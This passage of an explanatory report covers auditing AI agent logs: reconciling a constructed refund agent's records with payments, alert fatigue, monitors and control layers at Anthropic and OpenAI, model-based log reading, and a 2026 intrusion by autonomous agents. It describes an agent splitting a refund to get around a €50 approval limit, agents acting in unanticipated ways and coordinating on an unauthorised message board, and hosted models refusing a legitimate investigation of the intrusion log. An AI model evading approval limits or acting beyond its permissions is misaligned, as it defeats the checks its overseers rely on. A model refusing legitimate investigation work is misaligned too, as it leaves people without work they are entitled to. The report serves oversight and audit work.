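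Figuera's design mainly protects an agent's owner against a separate company that runs the agent. The constructed retailer both owns and runs its agent, so an external auditor would depend on the retailer to decrypt the receipts. Figuera also acknowledges that an agent that never calls a participating service produces no receipts, that a dishonest service could cooperate with the company running the agent, and that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts. Ordinary payment records are less elegant, but payment services already keep them.

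A second writer also creates another collection of private data. A model gateway stores complete customer messages, while a payment record may need only an identifier, an amount, a payee and a time. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention. Zhao also wants official guidance to advise companies to name a second writer for each class of consequential action and to reconcile the two records routinely.

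### Reconciling the refund agent's log

The constructed retailer pays its refunds through an outside payment service. Suppose that the service stores the order number with each payment and that only the refund agent can use the account. A program compares the two records for one morning and finds these cases:

| Order | Harness log | Payment service | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5512 (run R-0412) | €84: no answer to attempt 1, attempt 2 paid as P-7730 | P-7729 for €84 and P-7730 for €84 | The customer received two payments |
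| 5530 | €32 paid as P-7741 | P-7741 for €32 | The records match |
| 5547 | €41 paid as P-7745 | No payment | The log contains a refund that the customer didn't receive |
| 5561 | No entry | P-7752 for €140 | The harness didn't log the payment |
| 5570 | €45 paid as P-7760 | P-7760 for €54 | The sums differ |

The program has to compare the two records in both directions. It would miss order 5561 if it only looked up each logged payment at the service, and order 5547 if it only looked up the service's payments in the log.

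The auditor's claim is that a person approved every refund above €50 in advance. The €140 payment for order 5561 contradicts this if a complete approval log, kept outside the refund team's control, contains no approval for that order. If the only approval log is the harness's own, the auditor knows that the payment took place but not whether someone approved it. For order 5570, the log shows a sum below the €50 threshold, so an auditor who had only the log would have excluded that refund from the claim.

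Operators can also use these mismatches while there is still time to act. If the program runs every minute, Operator A could learn of the double payment in run R-0412 by about 10:07. The €140 payment might justify stopping the agent until someone knows why the harness didn't log it. Order 5547 is less dangerous, but a customer is waiting for money. The program should wait briefly before raising an alert, because a payment may reach one record a few seconds before the other.

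Whether operators can use such alerts depends on how many are false. If the reverse check wrongly flagged 37 in every 115 of the retailer's 2,000 daily runs, operators would receive about 640 false alarms a day. At 1 in 115, they would receive about 17. Even finding no false alarms in 140 genuine logs is compatible with a true rate of around 2%, or 40 a day. Matching payments by number and sum should be more reliable than matching free text, so the retailer could sensibly start there.

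The harness should log every alert and its explanation, and the payment records should remain available to the auditor in case it fails to. Alerts also protect the auditor's evidence. If a software update stops the harness from logging some refunds, an alert lets operators fix it the same day, whereas an auditor who found the gap six months later could only report that the entries were missing.

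## How should a log show operators what needs their attention?

Operators need to learn quickly about problems such as a payment missing from the harness's log, but nobody can find them by reading 100,000 entries a day. An exception view shows only the entries or runs that a monitor has flagged. The hypothetical retailer's two operators might see 50 alerts a day and open the entries behind each one. Software generates this view without deleting anything from the log, so auditors still have the other entries.

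### From entries to alerts

A monitor can flag entries in four main ways, and a company can combine them.

| Method | Constructed refund example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A refund above €50 with no earlier approval by a person | Anything the rule's author didn't think of |
| Threshold | More than 5% of payment attempts time out within ten minutes | Harm that stays just below the limit |
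| Anomaly score | A run with 90 actions when most have about 50 | Faults that have been there from the start and therefore look normal |
| Model monitor | The agent's reason for a refund contradicts the customer's photograph | Cases the model misjudges, which are hard to predict |

An anomaly score measures how far something departs from past behaviour, often in standard deviations, a measure of spread. If refund runs average 50 actions with a standard deviation of 8, a run with 90 actions scores (90 − 50) / 8 = 5. A high score means only that the run is unusual, since a customer with a complicated but honest complaint could produce the same score.

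The software then has to turn these flags into a list that people can work through. It assigns each flag a severity, which should reflect both the possible harm and whether an operator can still prevent it. It also groups flags with a common cause. If the payment service slows down for an hour, about 83 of the retailer's runs may time out, and the operators need one alert with all 83 attached. But one of those runs may be R-0412, where the retry may have paid the customer twice. A possible double payment should therefore stay a separate alert, even when a timeout caused it.

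Routing determines who receives an alert. An alert about a double payment should go to someone who can recover the money, and one about a missing log entry should go to an engineer. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware, and the security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

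Finally, each alert needs to include the identifiers of the run and the log entries that triggered it, so that an operator can check the alert rather than just believe or ignore it.

### Ten entries in 100,000

Suppose that 10 of the retailer's 100,000 daily entries need attention. A monitor flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

`true alerts  = 10 × 0.90 = 9`

`false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000`

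The monitor classifies 99% of entries correctly, yet fewer than one alert in 100 is worth opening. This is the base-rate problem. When the events a monitor looks for are rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces most of the alerts. The two operators would have 57 seconds for each alert if they did nothing else all day. Improving the catch rate to 100% would add only one true alert. Holding the total at 50 would mean allowing at most 41 false alerts, a false-alarm rate of 41 / 99,990, or about 0.04%, and about four in five alerts would still be false.

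Real security teams face similar proportions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that an American supercomputing centre collected over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Yang (2024), presenting the study, counted 227 reports of true attacks at the centre over two decades, or about 11 a year. Dividing one rate by the other gives more than two million alerts for each attack, but this is only a rough estimate because the periods differ and one attack can trigger many alerts.

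One remedy is for the monitor to judge each run as a whole instead of each entry. If the 10 important entries fall in 10 different runs, a monitor with the same two error rates per run would raise 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, because the retailer has only 2,000 runs a day. Grouping the entry-level alerts by run would not have this effect. If false alarms fell at random, 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of runs would contain at least one, and operators would have nearly 800 runs to open each day.

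Another remedy is to check in stages, starting with the quickest checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out an action. Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the user's project. A model then gives a quick yes or no on each remaining action and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to a slower pass, in which the model reasons before it decides.

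| | Harmless calls flagged (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower pass removes most false alarms but also clears some calls that the quick pass had rightly flagged. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

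A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still give the retailer 400 false alerts a day, ten times what it can handle. That rate works for Anthropic because a false alarm there usually just makes the agent retry once, and only repeated blocks reach a person. In an exception view, however, every false alarm takes up an operator's time.

### How many alerts a person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this question for decades. The best-known guidance is Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the original 1999 guidelines set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes, with two classed as manageable and five as probably too demanding. For the first ten minutes after a plant upset, fewer than ten alarms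 were classed as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, combines the American standard ISA-18.2 with EEMUA's guidance to define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires an operator to act. Many alerts about agents would not meet this definition, such as an alert about a first timeout that the harness resolves by itself. IChemE describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than an operator can manage effectively, for example more than ten in ten minutes.

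The retailer's two eight-hour shifts contain 96 ten-minute periods. With 1,009 alerts a day, each operator would receive more than ten per period, an alarm flood that lasts all day. With 50, an operator would receive about one every 19 minutes, well within EEMUA's goal. Up to 192 alerts a day would still count as manageable.

These limits are a starting point, not a measured human capacity. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, they rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote them. Many plants exceed them. Chemical Processing reports that 37 operator consoles in one industry study averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. An alert about an agent may also take longer to resolve than a pressure alarm, because the operator has to work out what happened over 50 actions. The retailer would be wise to stay well below 192.

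Plants also limit how many alarms get high priority. ABB, which sells control systems, cites EEMUA's recommended split of 5% high priority, 15% medium and the rest low. Under that split, two or three of the retailer's 50 alerts would be high priority. Companies find this hard to keep to. Hills, in a university thesis on one company's alarm records, found that the company assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow. Each team has reasons to consider its own alarms urgent, but when 15 alerts a day are marked urgent, the label does little to help an operator choose between them.

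### When a correct alert is useless

Alahmadi and colleagues studied analysts in security operations centres, whose job most resembles that of an operator who watches agents. These analysts receive alerts from many tools and decide which alerts indicate an attack. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. One interviewee said that 99% of alarms were false but that analysts still had to look at every one.

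The "false" alarms described in the interviews were of two kinds. Some had no event behind them. But many were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the pattern it was built to detect, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a database command that attackers use. Each sale set off an alarm, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also detected real attacks.

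The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. If the retailer's monitor flags refunds that never happened, an engineer has to repair the monitor. If it correctly flags second payments that customers were owed, it needs more context, such as a field that shows whether the order contained two damaged items. The distinction may also explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues didn't regard false positives as a major problem.

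The study by Alahmadi and colleagues is better evidence of why alerts fail than of how often they fail. Its figure of 99% false positives is one analyst's impression, and another survey respondent said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. The researchers also recruited participants through their own contacts, and five of the seven centres were in the UK.

Some unnecessary alarms have causes outside the monitor. Analysts at one centre investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool their colleagues had installed without telling them. Operators of an agent would have the same trouble if nobody told them about a new refund policy. Analysts who serve outside customers also tend to forward too many alarms, because they fear looking incompetent or being fined.

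### Approving without reading

Users of coding agents provide more direct evidence of how people judge a long series of mostly harmless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a few larger decisions than at many small ones. They may also reject a plan because they want something different, even if they see no danger in it.

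Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

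The decline over the session is consistent with alert fatigue. The overall figure may be lower than it would be in real work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the classifier the default. Still, an operator opening the fiftieth refund alert of the day is in a similar position, and a log entry that reads "approved by Operator A" is weak evidence that anyone considered the refund.

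Smaller studies point to the same habits. Before testing a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants how they handled prompts. Three said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make such decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that relaxes its rules because operators always accept an action may therefore be relying on approvals they gave only because they were tired.

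The wording of a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. An alert for the refund operators should therefore begin with the effect, "customer C-118 may have received €84 twice", and leave the tool's name to the underlying log entry.

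Companies can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. The retailer's €50 limit works similarly, because smaller refunds need no approval. However, operators won't see a fault that affects only small refunds unless a monitor looks for it.

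### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read runs in full, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. This monitoring covered 99.9% of the traffic and missed mainly unusual or local set-ups. Of tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

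This is at most about one moderate alert in 10,000 runs. At the same rate, the retailer's operators would see one every five days, so a model monitor can evidently raise few enough alerts for people to keep up with. It is harder to establish how much the monitor misses. OpenAI reported that it had flagged everything that employees noticed and reported themselves, but employees are unlikely to notice most of what happens in millions of runs.

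OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what their monitors read. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's own explanations nor the tools' output, so that an agent can't persuade it to make a wrong decision. Adding this material made the classifier worse at recognising overreaching actions. OpenAI's monitor uses the agent's reasoning because that reasoning can reveal an intention before any action looks suspicious. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary. To support both, the retailer's log would have to contain the agent's reasoning.

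OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests. The company suspended internal access and added a monitor that follows each run as it happens, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It has since tuned the system to interrupt less often.

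By late October, OpenAI had a system with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the first three, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes the fourth.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity and accept some false alarms in order to miss little |
| 1: reviewer | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
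| 2: investigator | An agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to test its findings |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, software compares the transcript with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person |

Internal coding traffic and training runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The last layer uses evidence beyond the agent's transcript, much as the retailer would compare its log with the payment service's records. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the system flagged a real incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

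The high coverage reported in March applied only to coding traffic. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running in the internal evaluations where the July intrusion at Hugging Face began. So a coverage figure is of little use to an auditor without a list of where agents run. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in the monitoring system as it stood in July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

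### Review by exception in medicines manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have long been allowed to review records by exception. *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, covers audit trails, which show who created, changed or deleted data. It allows a reviewer to read a list of the relevant entries or use an exception report, which it defines as "a validated search tool" for abnormal data or actions that the company has specified in advance.

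The MHRA distinguishes validating a report for its intended purpose from functional verification, which establishes only that the report presents the required information completely and consistently. For validation, the way the software generates the report has to match the company's written checking procedure, and the output has to suit the review that follows. A supplier's own test results aren't enough, because the supplier doesn't know how the company has configured the system or what it will use the report for.

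The constructed run R-0977 shows the difference between functional verification and validation. Suppose the retailer's exception report is meant to list all refunds above €50 with an empty approval field. It passes functional verification because it finds every such entry. But it misses the €120 refund in R-0977, because a faulty rule approved that refund and the field contains "config". The refund violates the retailer's procedure, which requires approval by a person. Validating the report against the procedure should reveal this problem before anyone relies on the report.

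Under the guidance, companies that build key actions into customised reports have to validate those reports and lock them against changes. Reviewers need enough knowledge and access to examine the original data. They have to sign and date the review and state whether they found any problems, so that an auditor can tell a review that found nothing from one that never happened. Administrator rights, which allow someone to delete data or change the system's configuration, should not go to people with a direct interest in the data.

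Fixed rules and thresholds for agents fit this approach well. Anomaly scores and model monitors fit it less easily, because what counts as abnormal is not fully specified in advance. A supplier may also update the model behind a monitor, and the company would then have to validate the monitor again. The retailer could rely on validated rules for its refund claim and use a model monitor to find additional cases.

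Making a drug is also more repetitive than answering complaints. The MHRA considers inconsistent processes with open-ended outcomes riskier than simple, well-defined tasks. Lessons from validating a report on tablet production may therefore not apply to an agent that can solve the same task in many ways.

### What the rules did not foresee

The main objection to exception views is that they hide problems their designers didn't anticipate. Suppose the refund agent starts to refuse valid claims from customers who write in Polish, and this affects 2% of runs. The retailer's rules all concern payments, so none covers a refusal, and the payment service's records match the log. The operators see no exceptions and reasonably conclude that all is well, while 40 customers a day lose money. If they had the full log on screen, they might at least come across one of these runs by chance.

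The simplest response is to restore that chance deliberately by having an operator read ten randomly chosen unflagged runs a day. Reading the 50 entries in a run without their payloads would take about five minutes. The operator would then have a better than 90% chance of seeing one of the refusals within two weeks, but would still have to recognise it as a fault. If a fault occurred in only one run out of 100,000, the average wait would be 27 years. Random reading therefore finds common problems that nobody thought of, but it hardly ever finds rare ones.

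OpenAI applies the same idea inside its system by having the reviewing model check a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. It does this partly because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. These checks can reveal what the probes miss, but not what the reviewing model also misses, so a company should still have people review some unflagged runs.

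To test a monitor on rare faults, a company can seed the stream with known violations and count how many the monitor flags. Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened its classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on others that were new to Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before the change, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Improving a classifier can thus create new gaps, and a company that repeats only the failed tests won't find them.

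Seeded cases can test the operators too, as the experiment with 1,053 testers did. The retailer could insert an invented double payment that moves no money and see whether anyone responds. The auditor would need to be able to tell such cases from real ones, without the operators being able to recognise them. To allow this, the retailer could give an outside witness a fingerprint of the list of test cases beforehand and reveal the list later. The fingerprint should include a secret random value so that nobody can use it to guess the list. Without the fingerprint, the retailer could pass off an embarrassing real refund as a test.

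But people can seed only the violations they can imagine. For example, OpenAI's existing tests missed unwanted behaviour that its model for very long tasks showed in internal use. The company then turned the incidents into new tests. The refund team could do the same with each fault that a customer or an auditor finds, or that turns up in a random reading.

A record of rule changes shows when operators stopped seeing certain alerts, though it doesn't find faults by itself. Suppose the operators receive too many alerts, and on day 90 a manager raises the threshold for unapproved refunds from €50 to €500. The number of alerts falls sharply. Without a record of the change, an auditor or a new operator might think the agent had improved. Suppressing a benign trigger should also be recorded, because a rule that ignores one customer's legitimate double payments may also ignore a later mistake.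 Each change should have its own entry with the old and new rule, the time, the reason and the person responsible. Before accepting a change, the retailer can run the new rule over last month's log and look at the alerts that disappear.

### What an auditor needs to know about the filter

An auditor who receives only the flagged entries can't tell how many violations the filter missed. If a filter misses 17% of violations, an empty list of alerts doesn't show that every refund complied. The auditor therefore needs information about the filter, which consists of the monitors and the rules that sort, group and suppress their alerts.

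| Information | What it lets the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Every version of the rules, thresholds, models and instructions, with dates | What the filter was looking for on a given day |
| The agents, runs and fields that the filter read, and any periods when it was off | Whether silence means that it found nothing or that it wasn't looking |
| Catch and false-alarm rates, with the test cases behind them | How much weight an absence of alerts can bear |
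| All alerts, including suppressed and dismissed ones, with the operator's decision and reason | Whether anyone saw a problem, and what they did about it |
| The selection method and results for unflagged runs | Whether people looked beyond the rules |
| The people who could change the filter | Whether somebody with an interest in the result could silence it |

Alert entries are themselves useful evidence. If the monitor flagged the double payment in R-0412 at 10:07 and an operator dismissed the alert at 10:08, the auditor knows that the retailer had the information in time to act. Companies may therefore be reluctant to keep dismissed alerts, so the harness should seal them with the rest of the log.

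The auditor can also ignore the operators' filter and run a different one over the full log. To check the claim about refunds above €50, this filter would select every payment over that sum and look for an earlier approval by a person, whether or not an operator saw an alert. It could use rules that nobody had thought of when the agent was running, such as one that finds refusals to customers who write in Polish.

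## Can a summary or a model's reading replace the full log?

Unlike an exception view, a summary replaces the log's entries with new text, usually written by a language model. It can reduce a 50-action refund run to a sentence, but the reader then depends on the model's choice of what to leave out.

Take another constructed run, R-1204. A customer reports that a €96 lamp arrived broken. The agent requests a refund of €96, and the harness holds the call because the sum exceeds €50. Before any operator responds, the agent withdraws the request and pays the customer €48 twice. Neither payment needs approval. The retailer could have four kinds of summary that cover this run:

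| Kind of summary | Who or what writes it | Constructed text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | The agent, at the end of the run | "I have refunded the full price of the damaged lamp." |
| Run summary | A separate model that reads the run's entries | "The customer reported a broken lamp. The agent checked the order and the photograph, then refunded €96 in two payments." |
| Summary of summaries | A model that reads many run summaries | "The agent handled 2,000 requests, mostly about damaged goods, and paid most of them in full." |
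| Cluster | Software that groups similar runs, with a model that names each group | "Damaged household goods: 640 runs" |

All four texts are true, but none mentions the held call, and without it nobody can tell that the agent got around the €50 limit. The run summary mentions two payments, which might make a reader wonder why there were two, but the summary of summaries and the cluster omit this clue.

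Even a careful summariser could easily make this mistake. The held call changed nothing outside the agent, the customer received the right amount, and the run ended well. For the customer, the hold is a minor detail. It is decisive only for someone checking whether the agent respected its limits, and the summariser may not know that anyone will check.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses layered summaries to look for misuse by customers who let its model Claude operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method, which has four steps:

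1. A model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt with Claude's response. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, in a fixed structure that includes the user's intent and any real-world outcome.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
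3. The model assigns the report a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. Anthropic uses these levels to decide which reports people should review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The second step lets the system detect harm that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and only the pattern across interactions distinguishes them. The instructions also tell the model to flag clearly harmful uses that they don't explicitly list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that clusters interactions across many users.

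Anthropic's staff compared summaries of interactions with the original text. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, and Anthropic has since replaced it, so current models may do better. But the ratings apply only to the question of harmful use. A rater looking for misuse by customers could reasonably have accepted the summary of R-1204 as complete.

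The reports in the second layer are harder to test. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable, but reviewers opened the original interactions only when a report seemed to describe a violation. This procedure is good at catching reports of violations that didn't happen, but it would rarely catch a report that described no violation because it had left something out.

Layers of summaries are hard to avoid at the constructed retailer's volume. At 300 tokens per run, one day's summaries would total about 450,000 words. The two operators could read roughly half of them at 250 words a minute if they did nothing else. If 2% of the summaries were seriously incomplete, as in Anthropic's test, that would be 40 runs a day, and the next layer would have the same gaps. Other systems face the same difficulty. *TraceSIR* (2026), for example, uses one model-driven agent to condense each trace, another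 to diagnose problems and a third to write a report. It acknowledges that its reports assume a moderate number of tasks and that very large collections may need further layers.

### Putting questions to the log

An auditor can have a model read the original runs to answer a specific question, instead of relying on a general summary. Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, is built for this. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post introducing the tool, says that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

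Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how Docent divides an investigation between database queries, which always give the same result, and readings by a model. An auditor who had come across R-1204 could look for similar cases as follows:

1. A query selects 100 runs in which the harness held a refund and the agent later made a payment.
2. A model reads each run separately and answers the question "Did the agent change the sum, the order or the reason after the hold?" This takes 100 model calls.
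3. A query collects the 100 answers.
4. A model reads all the answers in a single call and groups them, for instance into split payments, corrected order numbers and ordinary approvals.

Docent displays the inputs, prompt and output of every step, and users can require human approval before each reading runs. The final report cites the runs behind each claim. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the plan is the report's audit trail. These features make the investigation much easier to check than a summary of unknown origin.

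Several weaknesses remain. The model reads only what the first step's query returns, so it never sees a run whose hold the harness failed to log. If the model misses a split payment in the second step, the fourth step can't recover it, because that step uses only the model's answers. A step can cite only what it received directly, so the grouped findings can cite the 100 answers but not the log entries behind them, unless the auditor passes those along too. Docent also reuses stored results for any step that hasn't changed, which saves money but means that rerunning the same plan doesn't show whether the model would give the same answers again.

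### How well models find the decisive step

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models locate errors in agents' logs by comparing the models' answers with people's. It used 148 traces of agents that searched for information or repaired software. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The models had to name both the place and the type of each error. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of the errors in the search tasks and 5% in the software tasks. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and the longest traces were too long for three of the models to take in.

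The other common starting point is the Who&When dataset, built from failed runs in which several agents worked together (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). A model must name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, which later work defines as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

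Since then, the largest gains on these two tests have come from better reading methods. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 on the TRAIL traces in two ways. It did no better than Gemini had the year before when it read a whole trace in one pass. When their software prompted it about each step separately and then about the run as a whole, it gave the correct location and type for over 60% of the errors it reported.

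That result needs some caution because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which built the software, and their measure counts only the errors that the model reports. A reader that found one obvious error and missed ten others would get a perfect score. On a score that also penalises missed types of error, the improvement over a single pass was smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 for the search tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 for the software tasks.

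*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links each step of a run to the earlier steps whose results it used. A model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected later, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one Who&When case, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and the system reported a wrong total at step 19. The ranking from step 12 was correct, but the comparison had left out a film, so the model chose step 16, as the human annotators had.

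For long runs, DeFA gives the model one segment in full and summaries of the others. The model uses the summaries for context but still bases its detailed judgement on the original steps.

| Test | Reader | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, place and type (search tasks / software tasks) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass | 18% / 5% |
| | GPT-5.4, one pass | 15% / 1% |
| | GPT-5.4, step by step and as a whole | 62% / 64% |
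| Who&When, exact step | Best method in 2025 | 14% |
| | GLM-5.2, one pass | 18% |
| | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 53% |
| Who&When Pro, exact step | GLM-5.2, one pass | 70% |
| | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 80% |

Stronger models alone don't solve the problem. In *CatchBench* (2026), another test on failed runs, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step 45% of the time in a single pass. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. The test cut each step to 1,500 characters, though, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

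The high scores on Who&When Pro are less impressive than they look because its creators inserted an error into each run, and inserted errors can leave traces in the wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program to score each step on its own. It found the faulty step in 100% of runs from one agent system and 95% from another, using only the agent's reasoning. GPT-4.1 could see the whole run, but found the faulty step in 59% of runs from the system where Xu and Gao tested it.

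Xu and Gao also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not rely on these clues, so a high score from a model not trained on the benchmark may still reflect real checking. Models trained on the benchmark's answers did learn a shortcut. In one system, the agent's reasoning always stopped at the inserted error, and the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added harmless text after that point. A company that buys a specialised log reader should therefore ask for results on natural failures from its own agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also recommends comparing those results with rules that always select the first, middle or last step as the error, regardless of what the log contains.

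The 53% on Who&When is probably the better guide to what an auditor can expect, because the failures there are natural. It may still be too high for long runs, since runs in Who&When average only 22 steps. Those in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a newer collection of 1,140 natural failures, average 156. The constructed refund runs are 50 actions long.

An operator often needs only the rough location of an error. On Who&When, models that read the run in one pass came within three steps of the error in 61% to 73% of cases, about as often as DeFA did. An operator who read the suggested entry and the three on either side would read seven entries instead of 50, and would usually find the problem.

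An auditor's task is harder than the one these figures measure. In Who&When, the model is told that the run failed and only has to find where. R-1204 did not fail, because the customer got the money, and it has no obviously faulty step, because the retailer allows payments of €48. Judging steps one at a time can miss a split refund, just as it missed an agent's repeated useless searches in an example by Madvil and colleagues. Those searches became visible as a problem only across the whole run.

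### The Hugging Face intrusion, read through its logs

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tested how well models read logs during a real attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous agents reached several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring software, which uses a model to separate security signals from everyday noise, detected the intrusion by connecting several signals.

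Hugging Face did not identify any alert that its staff had failed to escalate, but the improvements it announced included alerting that reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that a serious signal may have waited during the weekend. If so, the monitor detected the signal, and the delay was in routing the alert to a responder.

The company then had models read the log of the attackers' actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The constructed refund agent writes that many entries in about four hours. The models built a timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It published no error rate, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating the analysis, so the case is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The company put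 the number of automated actions in the tens of thousands, so the log may not have captured all of them.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but they refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching an outside provider. Hugging Face advises others to test such a model before they need it. This advice also applies to operators of ordinary agents, because a log is most likely to trigger a provider's filters when something has gone badly wrong.

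Even the full log recorded only what the agents had done to Hugging Face's systems, not their reasoning or instructions. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had driven the attack. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI had the records that could explain their behaviour.

### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders read those records within weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions about what the agents had done, why, and whether they had concealed it. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

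OpenAI gave them two main sources:

- a copy of a message board that about 1,200 agents had used without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning, many of which ran to several million tokens

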